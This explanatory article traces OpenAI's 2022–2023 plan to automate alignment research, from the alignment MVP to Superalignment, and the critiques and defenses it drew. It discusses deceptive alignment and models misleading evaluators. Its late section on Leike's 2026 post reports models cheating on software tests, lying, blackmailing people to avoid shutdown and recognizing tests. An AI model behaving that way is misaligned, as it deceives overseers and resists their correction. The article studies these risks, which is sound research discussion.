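# How OpenAI's 2022–2023 plan to automate alignment research was received

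## What did OpenAI propose, and who responded?

In August 2022 OpenAI published a plan to train AI systems to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, had proposed the idea on his blog that March. In July 2023 OpenAI gave this work to a new team called Superalignment, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and set a four-year goal. Both men left in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. By then researchers outside the company had been arguing about the plan for nearly two years, and some thought the idea was unsound no matter who carried it out.

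### Human feedback and where it runs out

*What is the alignment problem?* (Leike, 2022) distinguishes two reasons an AI system can fail at a task. It may lack the capability, or it may be misaligned, meaning that it can do the task but doesn't do it as well as it could. For example, a translation model that was never trained on Finnish has a capability problem, while a chatbot that gives a flattering wrong answer when it could give the right one has an alignment problem. Capabilities research makes systems more able, whatever people use them for, while alignment research tries to direct that ability toward what people want.

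OpenAI's main alignment method in 2022 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3, a language model that had learned only to predict the next piece of text. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several model answers to the same prompt. The researchers used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. The researchers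 called the resulting model InstructGPT.

All of this depends on the contractor being able to tell the better answer from the worse one. It's fair to assume she can for a short summary or a polite email. But if a model has written a large program to a loosely worded specification, she might run it a few times, read some of the code, see nothing wrong and give it a high score, even though it has a serious bug in a case she never tried. Training on her scores rewards code in which she finds no bugs, and a sufficiently able model could get better at producing such code without producing fewer bugs.

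Scalable oversight covers methods that help people supervise AI work too difficult for them to judge unaided. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave the podcast host Daniel Filan the example of buggy code. A second model could read the program and write a critique that points to the bug. People are bad at finding bugs, but they can confirm one much more easily once it has been pointed out. The critique therefore improves the rater's scores, which improves the training signal.

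Recursive reward modeling repeats this step. Leike, Krueger and colleagues described it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), while Leike was at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. People train the first agent, $A_1$, with their own unaided feedback. When they train each later agent $A_k$, the previous agent $A_{k-1}$ helps them evaluate $A_k$'s work. If $A_k$ writes a novel, the helper might summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, so that the person can score the book without reading all of it. In another of their examples, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and a helper checks whether the experiments were sound and the result new.

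The scheme works only if helping to judge a task is simpler than doing it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They left open whether small mistakes by $A_{k-1}$ would grow into larger ones in $A_k$. They also warned that their research direction was not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. Four years later, OpenAI put the same method at the center of its stated approach.

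### The alignment MVP of March 2022

On 29 March 2022, Leike proposed what he called a minimal viable product (MVP) for alignment on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The term comes from business, where it means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike's alignment MVP was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

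He began from the possibility that people cannot find a complete, permanent solution to alignment by themselves. In that case, a team would do better to build a system that can help with the search than to insist on finding the solution first. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It would not need access to the open internet or the power to act in the world. It would not even have to be fully honest, in the sense of telling people everything it knew about a topic, as long as it sometimes told them something helpful.

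Leike also didn't think people needed a fundamentally new idea before they could build the system. He thought RLHF and recursive reward modeling might be enough to train it if people could recognize a good alignment proposal, perhaps with help from AI they already trust. His argument depends mostly on that condition, and much of the later dispute was about it.

Leike suggested starting with the tools then available, using code-writing models to help with his team's experiments and a language model trained on the field's papers and discussions to generate ideas. He granted that no existing system was anywhere near doing alignment research better than people, and that a system very close in design to an alignment MVP might speed up AI progress in general more than it sped up alignment.

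### The plan of August 2022

Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu turned the blog proposal into a company document, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), dated 24 August. They described the approach as iterative and empirical: try to align the most capable models available, see which methods work, and find out where they break. Their target was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. They divided the research into three pillars:

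1. learning from people's ratings, as with InstructGPT;
2. building models that help people judge what other models produce;
3. building models that carry out alignment research themselves.

OpenAI had results for the use of human feedback. It wrote that people preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained model 100 times larger, and that fine-tuning InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute (computing power) used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. The preference result and the compute figure come from different versions of InstructGPT. In the experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, people preferred a small version with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the network) to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The compute figure is for the large version, which also had 175 billion parameters. Fine-tuning it took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain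 GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second.) Raters preferred the large version to plain GPT-3 85% of the time.

These are strong results for work that contractors could judge, but they are much weaker evidence about work that contractors cannot judge, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledged. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that a disadvantage of their approach was that it did not directly address problems specific to superhuman systems. In the August plan, Leike, Schulman and Wu listed InstructGPT's remaining faults, including untruthful answers and unreliable refusals of harmful requests, and wrote that they did not expect RLHF to be sufficient for AGI.

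The team therefore worked on assisted evaluation. It had trained one model to summarize books through chapter summaries, which a person could use to check the full summary, and another to browse the web and supply quotations for checking facts. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested the idea most directly in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained models to answer questions about a passage and to critique such answers. In one example, the passage described a quiet king who took the narrator adventuring, and the answer placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, which the passage's last words ("Minecraft Steve") showed. Contractors who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than contractors working alone. When other people had written deliberately misleading answers, the assisted contractors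 found the planted flaw 50% more often.

That was evidence for the mechanism, but on a modest task. Most of the passages were short, and a patient contractor could have checked any answer by rereading the passage, so the experiment did not test the kind of work scalable oversight is meant for. Saunders and colleagues themselves called the results a proof of concept. They also compared how well a model could distinguish flawed answers from sound ones with how well it could describe the flaws, and found no clear trend of the second ability catching up with the first as models grew. They concluded that larger models still had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques.

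For the pillar that gave the plan its character, AI systems doing the research, there were no results at all. OpenAI's models were not yet capable enough, the authors wrote, and they wanted to start ahead of time. They knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought that finding one was probably very difficult. They proposed a loop instead:

- People align the current model as well as existing methods allow.
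- That model takes on a growing share of alignment research: having ideas, implementing them, studying the results.
- People review the research, with AI assistance, and keep what is good.
- The methods that survive review go into aligning the next, more capable model, which then takes its turn as researcher.

In such a loop, a method only has to be good enough for the next system, not for all future ones. People would move gradually from producing research to reviewing it, until the models did "almost all of the cognitive labor." Leike, Schulman and Wu justified this division of labor by claiming that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. They expected the necessary systems to be "narrower" than a general-purpose AI, with human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and therefore easier to align. They thought language models were suitable because the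 models had already absorbed much about human values from the internet and did not pursue goals of their own by default.

The loop also passes errors along. A flaw that reviewers miss in one model's research becomes part of the training of its successor. The authors came close to this point in the list of limitations with which they closed the document. There were five:

- The plan gave too little weight to robustness (making systems behave well in unusual or hostile conditions) and to interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). OpenAI was underinvested in both.
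- AI assistance in evaluation could amplify even subtle inconsistencies, biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant.
- Aligning AGI probably involves very different problems from aligning the systems of 2022. The authors expected a fairly continuous transition, but after a sudden jump or a change of paradigm most of what they had learned from InstructGPT might be of no direct use.
- The hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with a training signal, which was what the whole approach set out to engineer. The authors held that such a signal would be necessary in any case.
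- Models able to speed up alignment research in a meaningful way might be no easier to align than AGI itself. The least capable model that could help might already be too dangerous if people had not aligned it properly.

If the last of these is true, the loop never starts, because people would have to solve alignment before they could build the system meant to solve it. OpenAI acknowledged that in this case it would not get much help from its own systems. It did not estimate how likely this was or give a test for finding out.

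### Superalignment, July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), signed by Leike and Sutskever, gave the project a team and a deadline. The project now focused on superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, which Leike and Sutskever thought could arrive within the decade. They wrote that existing alignment techniques would not scale to such systems because people could not reliably supervise them. They proposed building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher," running it on vast amounts of compute, and using it to align superintelligence step by step.

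Leike told Filan that he pictured AI taking over alignment work one kind of task at a time, such as writing the code for an experiment or suggesting what to try next. To multiply a team's output a hundredfold or more, he said, AI would have to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. He expected the early automated researchers to first work out how to align a better version of themselves, as in the 2022 plan, rather than start directly on superintelligence.

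People would have to align the automated researcher itself before anyone could rely on it, and Leike and Sutskever set out three steps for doing so. First, they would develop a scalable training method, combining scalable oversight with research on how models generalize from tasks people can supervise to tasks they cannot. Second, they would validate the trained model by automating the search for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Third, they would stress-test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that their techniques detected the worst of them.

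The need for separate validation comes from deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues other goals but behaves as its trainers want because they are training or testing it. An honest research assistant and a deceptive one could produce the same work. Leike therefore wanted checks that were not used in training, so that training would not directly select for models that pass them.

The goal was to solve the core technical problems in four years, or by mid-2027, as Leike told Filan. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI said that success required a solution with evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community.

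Leike and Sutskever also promised compute, and they worded the promise in two ways. At the top of the announcement, they wrote that OpenAI was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." Further down, they wrote that "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" would go to the problem of superintelligence alignment. They called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. Because the promise was based on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more. The wording does not settle how OpenAI would spread the compute over the four years, or how much of it the Superalignment team itself would get.

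People soon repeated the promise in a looser form. TIME described it as 20% of OpenAI's available computational resources, and Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023). A source familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never said whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or some other schedule.

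### What changed between the two documents

The core idea was still to build an AI system that could do alignment research, align it well enough to trust, and have it help align its successors. According to Leike, most of the old alignment team joined the new one.

OpenAI's goal became much more ambitious between 2022 and 2023. In 2022, Leike, Schulman and Wu set no date and presented aiming for less than a full solution as an advantage. They thought they could "likely" build a useful research system without fundamentally new alignment ideas. A year later, OpenAI wanted to solve the core problem of aligning superintelligence by a fixed date, and Leike and Sutskever wrote that it needed "new scientific and technical breakthroughs." The two statements are compatible, because building the research system is a smaller task than aligning superintelligence, but they give quite different impressions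 of how much remained to be discovered.

The research program also addressed, at least on paper, the first limitation OpenAI had listed in 2022, its underinvestment in robustness and interpretability. The validation step now centered on these two areas. Deliberately training misaligned models was a new part of the plan.

Leike and Sutskever did not repeat the list. They wrote that success was not guaranteed, and added in a footnote that other assumptions could fail, such as the assumption that models would remain unable to detect and undermine supervision during training. They did not return to the possibility that the least capable useful assistant might already be too dangerous, although the target had moved closer to that danger, from "narrower" systems with human-level skill in the relevant fields to an automated researcher of roughly human level.

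### Documents and people

The first organized response came in December 2022, when Rob Bensinger's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* presented the views of his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They praised OpenAI for publishing a plan but disagreed with it, and invited readers to criticize it before they gave their own criticisms. The 2023 announcement got a similarly mixed response. Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the commitment but remained "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the method.

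| Date | Document or event | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Paper by Leike and colleagues | Recursive reward modeling |
| March 2022 | Paper by Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT and RLHF |
| 29 March 2022 | Blog post by Leike | The alignment MVP |
| June 2022 | Paper by Saunders and colleagues | Model-written critiques |
| 24 August 2022 | Plan by OpenAI | Three pillars, five limitations |
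| December 2022 | Post by Bensinger | Praise for publishing, disagreement with the approach |
| 5 December 2022 | Blog post by Leike | His reasons for optimism, with replies to objections |
| 5 July 2023 | Announcement by OpenAI | The Superalignment team, four years, 20% of compute |
| July 2023 | Essay by Mowshowitz | Support for the commitment, doubt about the plan |
| 27 July 2023 | Interview by Filan | Leike explains and defends the plan |
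| May 2024 | News reports by Fortune | Sutskever and Leike leave OpenAI |

The main participants were these:

- Jan Leike worked on human feedback at DeepMind, joined OpenAI in 2021 and co-wrote both the plan and the announcement; according to TIME, his interest in alignment went back to reading Ray Kurzweil and Yudkowsky.
- Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the Superalignment team with Leike.
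- John Schulman, another OpenAI cofounder, and Jeffrey Wu, a researcher on both the InstructGPT and the critiques papers, wrote the August 2022 plan with Leike.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had written about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades and rejected the use of AI to align AI.
- Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, shared Yudkowsky's rejection and pressed the point about what such research would require of an AI.
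- Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, put their position into writing.
- John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputed the claim that people can evaluate alignment research more easily than they can produce it.
- Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, defended that claim against Wentworth while expecting that delegation could still fail in many ways.
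- Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, went through the 2023 announcement passage by passage.

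## Why did Jan Leike think the plan would work?

OpenAI's August 2022 plan described a loop in which AI systems would help align their successors, but it gave little argument that the loop would work. Leike argued for it on his blog on 5 December, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), giving five reasons: AI had developed in a way that made alignment easier, the plan aimed at less than a full solution, evaluating research is easier than producing it, researchers could measure their progress and iterate, and language models would become able to do the work. He still thought developers would have to show that each new system was sufficiently aligned, rather than leaving critics to show that something had changed since the last one.

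### The good news from language models

Leike wrote that a few years earlier, the likely route to AGI had seemed to be deep reinforcement learning from scratch, in which a neural network learns by trial and error in games and simulated worlds. Such an agent would know how to survive or win but very little about people. Its developers would have to create a suitable objective from nothing, and probably also teach the agent about human society and what people care about. The August plan had noted that language models start out with much of this knowledge and without goals of their own, and Leike found it surprisingly easy to train them to behave better.

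He also thought the experiments had gone better than anyone could reasonably have expected. When he began working on RLHF, he considered it reasonably likely to fail, but after much tuning it worked on Atari video games with feedback from real people. Later work on summarization convinced him that a language model could learn a goal as vague as "write a good summary", which mattered because human values are vague too. InstructGPT impressed him most. He would have been amazed if people had preferred it to a model five times its size, and they preferred it to one over 100 times its size. By his count, the training took about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 episodes (single attempts by the model), few enough that people could have labeled every episode.

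The critiques experiment made Leike more confident in recursive reward modeling, because the model helped contractors so much even though it was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. He acknowledged that the result might be less impressive than it seemed, because the contractors may not have been very careful or a fairly weak model may be good at noticing random flaws.

Leike and his coauthors on that experiment emphasized different things about the gap between how well a model recognized flawed answers and how well it described the flaws. Saunders and colleagues stressed that the gap did not clearly shrink as models grew. Leike called this worrying, but he stressed that the gap was small to begin with and that his team had since struggled to produce a clean example of a large one, even with a code dataset made for the purpose. The small gap is reassuring about the models of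 2022, but the trend matters more for the plan because the automated researcher would be a much larger model.

Leike compared aligning current systems to playing a game on easy mode: losing would have been a bad sign, so winning must be some evidence that people can align superhuman AI. Success with chatbots supports that view only to the extent that it was more likely if the view is true than if it is false. Someone who expected human feedback to work on weak systems and fail on strong ones could accept all of Leike's results without changing her mind.

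In a discussion of the essay *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that reading human text clearly doesn't give a model all human values, or RLHF would be unnecessary. Another replied that a language model may be able to play many characters, some with the right values, and that RLHF picks those out and makes them stable. Even then, developers would have to know which character they had picked.

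### The other premises

Leike argued that evaluation is easier than generation, using examples from mathematics, sport, consumer products, employment and peer review. He conceded that none of these settled whether this is true of alignment research.

Leike argued for iteration because he thought a problem becomes easier to solve once researchers have a system that works a little and a rough way to tell whether each change improves it. OpenAI could judge InstructGPT and ChatGPT by which answers people preferred, and safety measures by how much time and effort people needed to break them. He acknowledged that the company did not yet have such a setup for aligning AGI, and that models would eventually learn to fool their human evaluators.

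Of his five premises, Leike wrote least about his confidence in language models. They had improved greatly in five years, and he expected them to keep improving. He saw nothing special about human cognition, so he thought they would eventually outperform his team at any task that takes a limited amount of text and returns text, which describes much alignment work. This was only an extrapolation in 2022, and it has held up best of the five premises.

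### The bootstrapping argument

Leike combined these premises in an argument structured like a mathematical induction. He argued that people have to manage only the first step of the August loop on their own, by aligning a system that can make more alignment progress than they can. The systems at each step can then supply the methods needed at the next.

Leike had several reasons to think the first step would be easier than aligning AI in general. As in March, he did not require the system to report everything it knew, since people would mistrust it anyway and discard whatever they could not rigorously check. He could also accept a high alignment tax, the extra cost of making a system aligned. A high tax may drive a commercial product's customers to a less careful competitor, but a research system used inside the company has no customers to lose. Leike added that the system could be narrower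 and less agentic than a general-purpose AI, a claim that critics disputed at length. He asked for more caution about the system's research, because it would shape the next generation of AI and an AI could try to gain power over people through that research.

The second half of the argument is that automation could relieve a shortage of researchers. In 2022 the field had more promising projects than people able to pursue them. Training a new researcher takes years, while a company can run another copy of a model as soon as it has the chips. If the copies do useful alignment research, the company can make progress on alignment by spending money on compute.

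How much automation can speed up research depends on how much human work remains. If AI takes over a fraction $p$ of the work and does it in negligible time, the team becomes at most $1/(1-p)$ times as fast. Automating 20% of the work makes the team at most 1.25 times as fast, 95% gives a factor of 20, and 99% gives the hundredfold gain that Leike described to Filan.

In December 2022, a LessWrong commenter objected that Google Docs helps his alignment research too, and that a tool that makes researchers 20% more productive is welcome, but nobody would call it a plan for solving alignment. If AI only assists researchers, talent remains the bottleneck, and adding chips doesn't remove it. Leike replied that one could ask how much goal-directed planning an AI needs to do 95% or 99% of the work, which accepts the commenter's point that the argument needs an AI that does nearly all of the research.

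### What the argument assumes

If people can align a system that does alignment research better than they do, they don't have to solve the whole problem by themselves. That is an advantage over approaches that require a complete theory in advance, but it depends on several assumptions that Leike did not establish.

OpenAI had conceded in the August plan that the first useful system might be no easier to align than AGI. The loop could start only if developers could use their own methods to align a system capable enough to contribute more to alignment than they did. Capability varies by field, and Leike hoped to take advantage of this by building a system that was strong in only a few. His experiments showed that developers could align a system roughly as capable as InstructGPT. They could not show how capable a system had to be to contribute more than its developers, since no model could yet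 do the research. He expected to settle the question empirically, with fairly mundane systems.

The same comparison suggests that people should hand over work as close to $c_u$ as they can. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends this for an even larger handover, in which AIs do virtually all the work on their successors and make the strategic decisions. The AIs should be only slightly more capable than the job requires. They must also not be scheming against people and, separately, must be good at the job.

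Each system must then pass alignment on to a more capable one. If each handover succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row succeed is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Leike gave no such figure, and better methods could raise the probability along the way, but a good first step isn't enough to guarantee that the tenth handover succeeds.

A reader of Leike's blog agreed that his methods could help align research assistants, but worried that alignment would keep lagging behind capabilities until a system was too powerful for people to control. More compute might not close the gap if some of the research has to happen in sequence, with each step depending on the result of the one before.

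### The objections Leike answered

Leike ended the December post with replies to objections that others had raised:

- Recursive reward modeling will fail on tasks where a model's errors, or its reasons, are too hard to bring to light.
- Automating alignment research is too similar to automating machine learning research in general.
- Only an AI too dangerous to run could do good alignment research.
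- A model may learn the wrong goal internally even if its developers reward the right behavior.
- Nobody knows how well trained behavior will generalize to new situations.

People argued separately about how similar alignment research is to general research, and about how dangerous an AI capable of doing the research would be. Leike's other replies show how much he was relying on human evaluation.

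The doubts about recursive reward modeling began with a problem about prime numbers. A dishonest model claims that a large number is prime. An honest model may have evidence from a statistical test that the number is composite, but to refute the claim in a debate it seems to need a divisor, which can be very hard to find. Leike answered that people can learn how the test works and accept its result as evidence. In the Miller–Rabin test, for instance, an odd composite number passes $k$ random rounds with probability at most $4^{-k}$, so the chance that ten rounds fail to detect it is less than one in a million.

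A harder case is a model that is reliably right but cannot explain why. The literature on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting AI systems to report what they know when people can't check it, describes an AI that designs drugs by predicting human biology in detail but cannot say why a drug is safe. Leike returned to the example of prime numbers to address this problem. If a model writes code that relies on its unexplained belief that a number is prime, the evaluation assistant can point out the missing evidence, and people then discard the code, whether the model is right or is trying to sneak in a bug.

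This rule is safe as long as the assistant detects every unsupported step. It also leads people to throw away good work, and Leike granted that they could lose a lot this way. In the worst case, they would have to do such tasks themselves. He thought alignment research could tolerate a larger alignment tax than most work, and that the hardest obstacles would be elsewhere.

Inner misalignment occurs when a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. Leike had seen no convincing demonstration of this in OpenAI's language models, though others had shown that learned goals can generalize wrongly. He proposed to address it through continued supervision. If people have a reward function they can trust in a new situation, they can see when the model goes wrong and retrain it. They also need to detect when the situation has changed, and where mistakes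 are serious, they must keep the model away from unsafe states until they have retrained it.

The reply works best for a model that goes wrong visibly and gradually. The commenter who had brought up Google Docs agreed that judging what a model does is usually easier than doing the work, but he distinguished this from judging why the model does it. He said a model with bad motives might choose outputs because they mislead the evaluator. Leike accepted that motives matter, but thought it mattered whether they came from the reward model, which researchers can test extensively and perhaps partly interpret, or from an opaque process inside the system. He remained optimistic about testing both the reward model and the behavior.

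Leike was more cautious about generalization than the people who raised the objection. He wrote that developers should try hard to avoid depending on it, because once they stop evaluating a system's work they are "flying blind" and may learn too late that its good behavior no longer generalizes. He wanted highly capable systems to always face some chance of human supervision, including after deployment. By 2023 he had given generalization a larger role. It was part of the Superalignment team's program, and that December he wrote about combining it with scalable oversight.

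LessWrong readers also raised an objection that was not on Leike's list. One argued that alignment research includes philosophical problems, such as what it means to help someone whose goals are confused, so OpenAI would have to automate philosophy too. Leike said he was less optimistic about that than about the more technical parts of the field, because it's easier to imagine an AI writing a persuasive manifesto that nobody can refute than an equally persuasive false claim about mathematics or data. But he doubted that preventing the most serious risks required solving many new philosophical problems, and thought people could postpone some of the others. The reader answered that even a short list of necessary ones would be a big problem.

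### Support with reservations

Leike's proposal had sympathetic readers before he wrote this defense. In a comment under an Alignment Forum link to the March 2022 post, Paul Christiano wrote that a significant part of his own optimism came from weak AI systems helping with alignment. He thought that making sure early AI systems produce good alignment research was "comparably important" to doing the research directly.

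Christiano supported the goal of automating alignment research, but he did not conclude that a team could safely wait for AI to do the work. AI systems might become catastrophically dangerous before they solved alignment, or remain bad at some parts of it, so human work would still be needed. People might struggle to recognize progress. Some work might require a long series of steps that adding labor late could not speed up. Alignment might even be insoluble, in which case it would be better to find out early. He saw most of these as reasons to do more alignment research by hand, partly because people who are good at a job know better how to automate it.

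Another commenter there thought there was about a 30% chance that the most valuable time to work on alignment would come once models could do the research. A third guessed that developers would get useful alignment work out of models for five to ten years or more before those models became deceptive.

### Leike's verdict in January 2026

After leaving OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, where he leads the Alignment Science team. In January 2026 he wrote in *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", that he had never been more optimistic about alignment.

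Leike had been nervous only months before. One of his reasons in 2022 for thinking the plan would work was that AI had moved away from agents trained by trial and error, but developers had since begun using large amounts of reinforcement learning to make language models reason and act. Several of the resulting models behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail people in experiments to avoid being shut down. In 2025 Leike wrote an internal memo about his concerns, but he said it did not age well.

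He changed his mind mainly because of automated auditing. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the tested model can prevent only by harming people. The auditing model tries to provoke misbehavior, and a separate model judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. To reduce blackmail and similar behavior, Anthropic added some training examples, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. From Sonnet 4.5 up to the time of writing, the rate of such behavior in these tests was essentially zero.

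A model might do well in such tests because it recognizes them as tests. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 better at recognizing tests, and the final model recognized them less often and misbehaved less. If test recognition had been suppressing a lot of bad behavior, misbehavior should have risen. Leike still called the audits very imperfect, and he said he could not speak for other companies' models on test recognition.

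Leike kept the modest goal almost unchanged. He wrote that people have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it, rather than align superintelligence directly. He still expected the automated researcher to emerge through small improvements to existing models, with time to adjust the safeguards. He could now support his confidence in language models with examples. At the beginning of 2025 Anthropic's researchers wrote most of their code by hand, and a year later Claude wrote almost all of it. Claude also ran standard experiments mostly by itself and did most of the reading of model transcripts.

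The gain in output was far smaller than that list might suggest. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Taken literally, their answers mean the tools made the remaining staff about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. That is close to the 20% improvement that the LessWrong commenter had said would not count as a plan.

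Leike said that the hard problem was unsolved. Researchers could still understand what their models produced, and many current methods would no longer work the same way once they couldn't. Much of Anthropic's scalable oversight research in 2025 had focused on difficult tasks without clear right answers, which include alignment research. It had made little progress, for reasons Anthropic did not really understand. Leike hoped to get around this by automating areas where researchers can measure success. Where judgment is needed, he hoped to let models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results.

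Colleagues shared both halves of this assessment. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, agreed in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that the crucial test would be overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

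A reader of Leike's post argued that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model, or a few closely related models, do most of a field's research, they may share the same mistakes, which would make replication less reassuring. Suppose a wrong result has a 10% chance of surviving one check. Its chance of surviving three independent checks is 0.1%, but if all three share the same blind spot, the chance stays at 10%. The reader added that all parts of research involve judgment calls, even structuring code and choosing which results to plot, so people cannot isolate the uncertain part and check only that.

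## Why did Yudkowsky and Soares welcome the document but reject the plan?

A few days before Leike published his defense of the plan, Rob Bensinger posted a challenge from Yudkowsky to the companies building AGI and the readers of LessWrong. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's approach but strongly supported the company's decision to write it down and publish it.

Yudkowsky and Soares welcomed the document for practical reasons. A company that writes a plan has to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can see whether they fit together. If evidence later overturns an assumption, the company can work out which of its decisions depended on it. A written plan is therefore useful even if nothing goes as planned. Yudkowsky and Soares also hoped that companies would compete to have the most sensible plan.

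Bensinger therefore asked Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans too. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had one, even in secret. Soares guessed that individuals at both companies had plans or pieces of plans, but that the organizations had not agreed on any. Bensinger said a company could leave out ideas that might speed up capabilities research, and its plan could branch where it expected to learn something important. But he wanted more than a promise to build AGI and then be especially conscientious about safety.

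Bensinger had not shown the companies a draft. When he also posted the challenge on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that a paid and influential researcher should have contacted the companies first. Bensinger answered that a norm of checking first would discourage criticism of AI companies. He said that if the companies did have plans, he would gladly correct the post, and people should trust MIRI's impressions less. By March 2023 DeepMind's alignment team and Anthropic had both written up plans, though the challenge may not have prompted them.

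### The critique that was still to come

Bensinger's post only briefly described Yudkowsky and Soares's disagreement with the plan. They saw it as a variant of using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". OpenAI's first automated researcher would be only as well aligned as existing methods could make it, and people would then rely on it for the part of the problem they had not solved. Leike could have accepted much of this description, since he was willing to use an imperfectly aligned system if people checked its work.

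Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately held back their arguments. They were considering writing a critique, but asked readers to write their own first and make theirs unnecessary. They worried that the field might notice fatal flaws in a plan only when someone at MIRI pointed them out. Yudkowsky also asked readers to disclose any ideas they had heard from someone at MIRI.

The full critique does not seem to have appeared. Soares came closest with *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), which he called "a fragment of my answer" to the question of where plans like OpenAI's fail. His *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023) was about a different document, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had shown him a draft. Yudkowsky gave some of his reasons after a podcast interview in 2023 and commented again when OpenAI announced Superalignment. The most detailed responses to the August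 plan came from the readers who took up the challenge.

### What Bensinger recommended instead

When a commenter asked what MIRI's own plan was, Bensinger distinguished what he would advise AI companies to do from what MIRI was doing.

Bensinger advised the companies to aim for a pivotal act, an action that would end the "acute risk period" in which someone could destroy the world by building a misaligned AGI. Yudkowsky had used destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI models, as a rough illustration of the scale involved, though not as a proposal. Bensinger thought a company should look at all the acts that would be sufficient and choose the one for which an AI would be easiest to align, probably the one requiring the least cognitive ability.

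Bensinger took this advice from Yudkowsky's "principle of minimality". According to the principle, making the first AGI slightly more powerful makes it slightly more dangerous, so developers should choose the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI. That may not be the plan with the fewest risky physical steps. For example, an AI might be dangerous if it searched every field at once for strategies to reach a goal. Developers could build a system that normally searches within one field, make wider searches rare and visible, require permission for each one, and check the results.

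Leike's alignment MVP was meant to be a limited system that would help align more capable ones. Bensinger instead wanted a limited system to remove the immediate danger, so that humanity would no longer be in a race to align the next system. Soares considered alignment research a particularly tricky job to give an AI.

Bensinger's advice was also only an outline. He did not name a pivotal act or explain how a company would align the AI that performed it. Another commenter thought that even if humanity needed a pivotal act, recommending one to the leading AI companies was a mistake. The commenter argued that carrying one out would take very good judgment, and that capabilities researchers had shown poor judgment by doing capabilities research at all.

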